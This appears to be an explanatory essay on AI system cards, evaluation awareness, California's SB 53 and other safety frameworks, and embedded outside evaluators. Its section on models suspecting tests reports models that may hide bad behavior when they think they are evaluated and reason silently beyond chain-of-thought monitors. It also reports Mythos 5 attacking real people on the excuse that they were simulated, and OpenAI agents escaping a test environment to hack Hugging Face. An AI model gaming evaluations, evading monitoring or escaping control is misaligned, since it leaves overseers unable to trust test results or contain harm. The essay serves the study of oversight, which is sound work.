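Damaging statements in a model card or system card are easier to believe than flattering ones, because a careless company has less reason to make them. But a developer that reports one bad result may still have hidden a worse one, and the admission can make the rest of the document seem more honest than it is. When a card reports that a model does worse than its predecessor in some way, competitors and journalists at least have something specific to ask about.

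Outside critics use this material. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 section by section within two days of its release. One passage describes a trial in which experts used the model to plan research on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed it.

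Mowshowitz also rejected Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Readers could compare that estimate with the card's reasoning only because Anthropic had published its reasoning and given METR access. Critics can argue in more detail with a company that explains its decisions than with one that publishes nothing.

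When critics attack a poor card more strongly than a missing one, they penalize the more open company and give others a reason to stay silent. Suppose a developer finds that its new model sometimes deceives users. Publishing the finding would bring a week of headlines, while publishing no card might bring one complaint about missing documentation. Critics who read about a model's fault in one company's card should therefore check whether its competitors tested for the same fault and what they found.

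Critics should still be tough on poor cards. A 200-page document with a misleading conclusion can do more harm than no document, because readers may think someone has dealt with the problem. But critics should be at least as suspicious when a company gives a vague result or none as when its competitor publishes a bad one.

### When a model suspects a test

Even a complete and honest card may not show how an AI model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Food labels don't have this problem, since a cereal contains the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as in a kitchen. Carmakers have exploited a similar weakness by programming engines to run cleaner during emissions tests, but an AI model can behave differently during tests without anyone deliberately programming it to.

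Models now very often consider whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes research in which, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not believe it, and even if it does, it may not behave differently.

How much this weakens a good result depends on how the suspicion changes the model's behavior. Suppose that half of all models are safe, and that safe models pass a test 95% of the time. Unsafe models suspect a test in 96% of runs, and in the other 4% they pass only 20% of the time. The table applies the formula for revising odds to three cases.

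| Effect of suspicion on an unsafe model | Unsafe models that pass | Ratio of safe to unsafe pass rates | Chance that a model that passes is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| It hides the bad behavior half the time | 58% | 1.6 | 62% |
| It always hides the bad behavior | 97% | 0.98 | 50% |

In the last case the test is uninformative, even though the developer has reported every result truthfully. All the figures except the 96% are invented, but they show that a card needs to include an estimate of the effect of suspicion as well as its frequency.

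Anthropic has tried to measure part of this. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method in the card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews records of its behavior, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

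Outside testers also have difficulty evaluating models that recognize when they are being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from the Claude Opus 4.6 card about Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated. Anthropic included that reservation in the card, and without it the statement would have been true but quite misleading.

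UK AISI gave a similar warning about some of its own results. In its tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested may also become harder to detect. Researchers often find it by reading the model's chain of thought, which works only if the model writes the suspicion down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do that much reasoning silently could presumably also work out silently that it is being tested.

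A model's belief that it is in a test doesn't always improve its behavior. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that replayed the situation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

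Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is real. This makes a card's unflattering results more informative than its flattering ones. A model may behave well because it is being tested, but one that uses a weak excuse to attack in a simulation could use the same excuse outside it.

The newer models' good results are hard to interpret. Later Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' greater awareness of the test. Customers will see the benefit if training explains the improvement, but may not if test awareness does.

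More realistic tests are one way to find out. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The models could not reliably tell the simulation from real use, so a good result there is stronger evidence than one from an obvious test. But Mythos 5.2 is several generations newer than Opus 4.1, so evaluators would have to check whether it can tell the difference.

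## Safety frameworks after the law made them compulsory

When a system card reports a worrying result, readers often can't tell what result would have stopped the release. A safety framework is supposed to settle that beforehand. The developer names a dangerous ability, says how it will test for it, sets a threshold, and promises safeguards for any model that crosses it. For example, a developer might promise to test whether a model can help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon and, if it can, to block such requests and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Anyone with both documents can then compare what the developer did with what it said it would do.

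METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of such policies to METR's own proposal in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments to maintain and follow these policies. METR later counted twelve developers that had published one.

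Many of the promises were vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledges that a young field will naturally score badly against industries with decades of practice. But it found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to judge whether a company had kept them. This vagueness became a legal problem once California made such promises binding.

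### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, which would have made developers of the largest models hire outside auditors every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's report, and an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

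The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | Who sees the result | Deadline |
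|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | The public | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
| Summarize the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public | By the day of release |
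| Summarize catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

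The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including setting thresholds, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, securing model weights and handling incidents. The statute sets no minimum for any of them, so a developer could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

Developers can publish the report on a new model as part of a system card. They may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

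Under SB 53, a large developer that publishes nothing, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, and only the state attorney general can sue. The law protects employees who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that the attorney general will therefore depend on news stories, whistleblowers and suspicion.

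The computing threshold also leaves gaps. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, though it expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. It also warned that more efficient training might produce more dangerous models below the threshold. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were already below it, although tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

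### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have set different rules and penalties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026 and finds that they differ on key definitions and scope. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It allows 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois lawmakers unanimously passed an audit requirement for frontier AI in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Published Its AI Governance Framework Before the Laws Required It*.

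The European Union's AI Act uses a lower computing threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories send a full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary. The Code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework must contain, including measurable tiers of risk and an explanation of how the developer decides that a risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

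### Why the law can reward vague promises

Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that lies in more than half of its answers on a named test, and another promises to "apply appropriate safeguards against dishonesty". Each then releases a model that lies in 60% of its answers on that test. The attorney general could prove the case against the first developer from its own system card, but would have to persuade a court that the second developer's safeguards were not appropriate. The first developer took on more legal risk by telling the public more.

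An organic farmer can't reduce the risk of a violation this way, because the Department of Agriculture writes the rules for organic farming, whereas under SB 53 the developer writes its own.

The wording of the statute strengthens the incentive. A developer isn't liable for a false statement that was reasonable at the time and made in good faith, but the penalty for breaking a framework has no such exception. A developer that departs from a detailed promise for a sensible reason therefore still violates the law, unless it changes the promise. Changing it is easy, because the developer only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the statute doesn't require the justification to be good.

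The law also pushes some developers toward more detail, since a company with hardly any framework now has to cover all ten subjects. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also says the frameworks have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. So the thinnest frameworks have probably improved, but whether SB 53 discourages detail has to be judged by what happened to the most detailed one.

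### Anthropic's two documents

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), to satisfy the new law and other regulations. The RSP would remain a voluntary policy describing what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, Brittney Gallagher criticizes this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. According to Gallagher, the FCF is significantly thinner than the RSP and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Only Anthropic's vague promises are then legally enforceable, not its detailed ones. Gallagher expects other developers to follow if the most safety-conscious company treats the law as "an exercise in minimizing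 its commitments".

Anthropic has reasons for keeping the RSP and the FCF separate. The RSP uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 sets the threshold at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The two documents also cover different risks. According to Anthropic's July 2026 description, the RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The FCF also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, so it is broader than the RSP, even if it commits Anthropic to less on each risk.

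These differences explain why Anthropic needed a second document, but not why it should be less firm on the risks that both cover. Anthropic could have copied the RSP's safeguards against biological weapons into the FCF and accepted liability for them.

SB 53 still applies to the RSP in part, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic lied in the RSP about its current safeguards, California could sue. But if Anthropic sincerely made a promise in the RSP and later abandoned it, the penalty for breaking a framework wouldn't apply, because Anthropic has designated the FCF as its framework.

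### The 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic announced the FCF, it wrote that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition grows. About two months later, it withdrew the central commitment of its RSP, a pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had repeated that original pledge. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

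Anthropic kept the earlier versions of its policy online and published its reasons for the change. Anthropic (2026) explains that the thresholds proved much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic adds that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the safeguards the old policy planned for later models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cites a RAND report which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

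Anthropic also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

Some conditional promises to delay remain. If Anthropic has a model capable of dramatically speeding up research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't match their precautions. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, so outsiders are unlikely to know.

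The new policy does require Anthropic to publish more. Every three to six months it must issue a Risk Report, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. It must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and report whether it met them. Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory only if it covers a model above the research threshold and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report.

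Public scrutiny improved the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in at least one place. Version 3.0 set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February, took effect in July.

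Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. In an account that Gallagher quotes, he says the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But the restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles faced a weaker version of it, and their scores bunched at exactly 90. A strict threshold can make a company less honest about a test result when it both runs the test and faces the consequences of failing.

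GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow, but warns that competitors may use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the revision. Both positions are reasonable, because the old pledge would have been valuable only if Anthropic had kept it when doing so was hard. The revision is evidence that Anthropic would not have, at least if competitors continued development. Anyone who took the 2023 pledge as a forecast of Anthropic's conduct was overconfident. The new text is a more accurate forecast, though the policy it describes is less reassuring.

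### OpenAI follows the same pattern

OpenAI has also separated its voluntary policy from its legal one. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced in May 2026, is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices the law does not require.

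Parts of the document are quite specific. It describes three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second weapons tier, for instance, covers a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The document may be this detailed because the EU Code requires measurable tiers, in which case a law can make companies disclose particular information by requiring it explicitly.

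The promises attached to the tiers are much weaker. OpenAI says it will apply "appropriate" safeguards and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but the sections on risk and safeguards don't define an acceptable level or list what each tier requires. OpenAI considers test results when deciding whether a model has reached a tier, but the decision is a "holistic judgment". It calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. Readers can learn from the document which abilities worry OpenAI, but they could rarely show that OpenAI had broken its promises.

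### The size of the fine and other reasons for vagueness

The maximum penalty of $1 million seems too small to explain so much caution. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, a rate at which it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. The statute has no rule for counting repeated violations, so a series of them could cost more. A European fine of 3% of the same revenue would be $600 million.

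A developer's lawyers would probably worry less about the fine than about the lawsuits and lost customers that could follow an official finding that the company broke its own safety rules. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that it will one day break a specific promise. The expected fine is at most $100,000. If lawsuits and lost customers would cost another $200 million, they add $20 million to the expected cost, and the fine is about 0.5% of the total. The $200 million is invented, but under any similar assumption a tenfold increase in the fine would hardly affect whether the developer makes the promise. People injured in an accident could also cite a broken promise as evidence of negligence, which gives developers a reason to avoid specific promises even where no safety law applies.

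Liability seems to be only part of the explanation. Anthropic made the RSP less binding while it was still voluntary, so SB 53's penalty can't be the direct reason. Anthropic's stated reasons, competition and uncertain tests, would lead a company to avoid firm promises with or without a statute. SB 53 probably influenced the decision to write a separate legal document more than the decision to withdraw the pledge. Two companies are not much evidence for either claim, and both had other reasons for what they did.

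### Three disputes over whether a promise applied

Gallagher describes three cases in which the Midas Project believes a developer failed to follow its own policy. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so the companies' replies matter.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that rating should have triggered misalignment safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. These safeguards protect against a model that acts contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards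 only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability that, on its reading, determined whether the requirement applied.

The second case concerns Google, which updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model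 card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on this new model. If so, the public used the model for seven days without a published evaluation. The timing supports this inference but doesn't prove it. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but each developer explains in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial.

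xAI had made the most precise promise of the three companies. In August 2025 it adopted a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. One score near a limit doesn't show that a company trained or tested its model to pass, but it is where one would expect to find a model that had only just passed.

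All three companies argued that their rule didn't cover the case, and none disputed the numbers. A framework therefore has to specify which models and updates a rule covers, as well as precise thresholds. Someone other than the developer also has to be able to settle disagreements before the release.

These cases also show that publishing the policies has some value. The Midas Project could identify Grok Code Fast 1 as a possible violation only because xAI had named a test, set a limit and published the score. If xAI had promised only "appropriate honesty", readers would have known less and had no specific commitment to dispute.

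### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold.

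The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which is closest to what happened, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen during a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applied. The state could have replied that a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model escape, but it accepted that the incident was not reportable.

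The gap matters because near misses are useful evidence, and a definition that requires an injury will exclude most of the events from which regulators could learn how models escape. Even reportable incidents reach the public only as anonymized totals in a yearly report, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor such models for conduct that could get past an outside organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger protections against models that evade a company's internal controls. The proposed definition closely fits the July hack, but it might not cover a model that sabotages its own developer's safety research without accessing anyone else's computers. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should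 have signed the original bill.

OpenAI's request would burden the company with duties that SB 53 had not imposed. But the new duties would also apply to its competitors, and by August OpenAI had strong reasons to look cooperative. It was also rewriting its own safety rules in response to the hack.

### The case for flexible rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House, sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead.

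Recent experience supports Ball. When Anthropic wrote the first RSP in September 2023, language models were mostly chatbots. Two and a half years later, they could operate computers and write software on their own, and Anthropic had found its lists of required controls "overly rigid". Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026. If a legislature had written the 2023 lists into law, it would have needed a new bill for each revision, and companies would meanwhile have spent money on controls that no longer addressed the main danger.

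An official test could also do harm, as the tar test did once manufacturers designed cigarettes around the machine. If California had required a particular biology test in 2024, by now either every leading model would fail it or every leading developer would have trained its models to pass. A company that passed could present the result as government approval. Under SB 53, developers can replace a test when it stops working, and outsiders can compare the tests that different companies chose. Such comparisons made the three disputes public without any official standard.

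Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but argues that the companies subject to them shouldn't either. Ball's argument is also much stronger for methods than for commitments. A legislature can require each developer to choose a test of deception, publish the limit before running the test, state which models the limit covers, and announce any change before relying on it, all without knowing which test is best. SB 53 requires none of these. Such requirements would have forced xAI to say in advance whether its limit covered coding models, and OpenAI to say whether its safeguards depended on autonomy.

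Such a rule would still let a developer choose an easy test or a generous limit. Readers would know exactly what the developer had promised, but most could not judge whether the promise was demanding, because that takes expertise and access to the model. Shoppers have the same difficulty with a label whose standard they don't know.

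## Who checks AI disclosures and what checking changes

A disclosure that the public never reads can still protect people if an intermediary reads it and can act on it. A hospital group can decline to buy a model whose system card shows poor results on medical questions. A regulator can fine a developer for leaving something out, and an insurer can charge the developer more for cover. Journalists and rating organizations lack these powers, but they can alert buyers, regulators and insurers.

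Intermediaries also make careful reading affordable. If a specialist needs 40 hours to study a system card and charges $150 an hour, the work costs $6,000. No ordinary user would pay that, but a million users could split it for less than a cent each. But each user would rather let the others pay, so the money usually has to come from a donor, a government or the developer itself.

Insurers could be an exception, because they lose money when a risk they cover turns out worse than they expected. But some want to exclude AI risks from their policies, which would give them little reason to read about those risks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urge governments to decide soon whether to allow such exclusions.

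That often leaves the developer to pay, and an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on about half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

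The researchers assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians then repeated the readings at some of the plants without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, much like the restaurant scores in Los Angeles. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came more from incentives than from character.

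Plants with the reformed audits also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much readings vary from plant to plant. Better information helped because it went to a regulator with the power to close factories, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat visits mattered most. AI is also harder to audit than chimney smoke, because competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is trying to deceive them, whereas technicians using the same instrument should get similar smoke readings.

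### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work on their premises. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the six evaluators can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and have company computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove confidential information.

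Evaluators need to work inside AI companies because some of the danger arises before a model is finished. Outsiders have usually tested the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the agents that hacked Hugging Face, because that happened much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the model also can't tell whether the company monitors it properly or responds when it misbehaves.

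| | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | Anthropic, by agreement with METR |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | METR's donors, though Anthropic has supplied free use of its models |
| Who checks the auditor? | Usually nobody | Technicians who repeat some readings | Nobody with the same access |
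| Who gets the findings? | The regulator | The regulator | The public, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR does better than the ordinary Gujarat auditor on payment, but not on selection or checking. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which puts it in the unusual position of being able to risk displeasing a company. Anthropic says that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. Another of Anthropic's evaluators is Accenture, a consulting firm that is far too large to depend on Anthropic but earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude.

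OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the research group Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "meta-transparency" rights, which let Apollo tell the public what conditions and limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower job, a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation.

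In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. Mowshowitz also thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met a weaker commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

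### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show that an outsider with access can identify weak evidence in a disclosure. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered poor evidence of the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

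The next report, in August, had a more telling gap between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

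The number matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true. But a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that the company was safely below the line, when it was so close that it wasn't sure it was below. Only someone who had read both versions could correct that impression.

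METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, they found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or because its earlier scores were too low.

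METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on whether AI has to produce the whole doubling or only most of it. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reads the policy as requiring an overall doubling that is plausibly due to AI, and thinks Anthropic has already passed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the private evidence.

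### Where the checking stopped

Most readers can't see that evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

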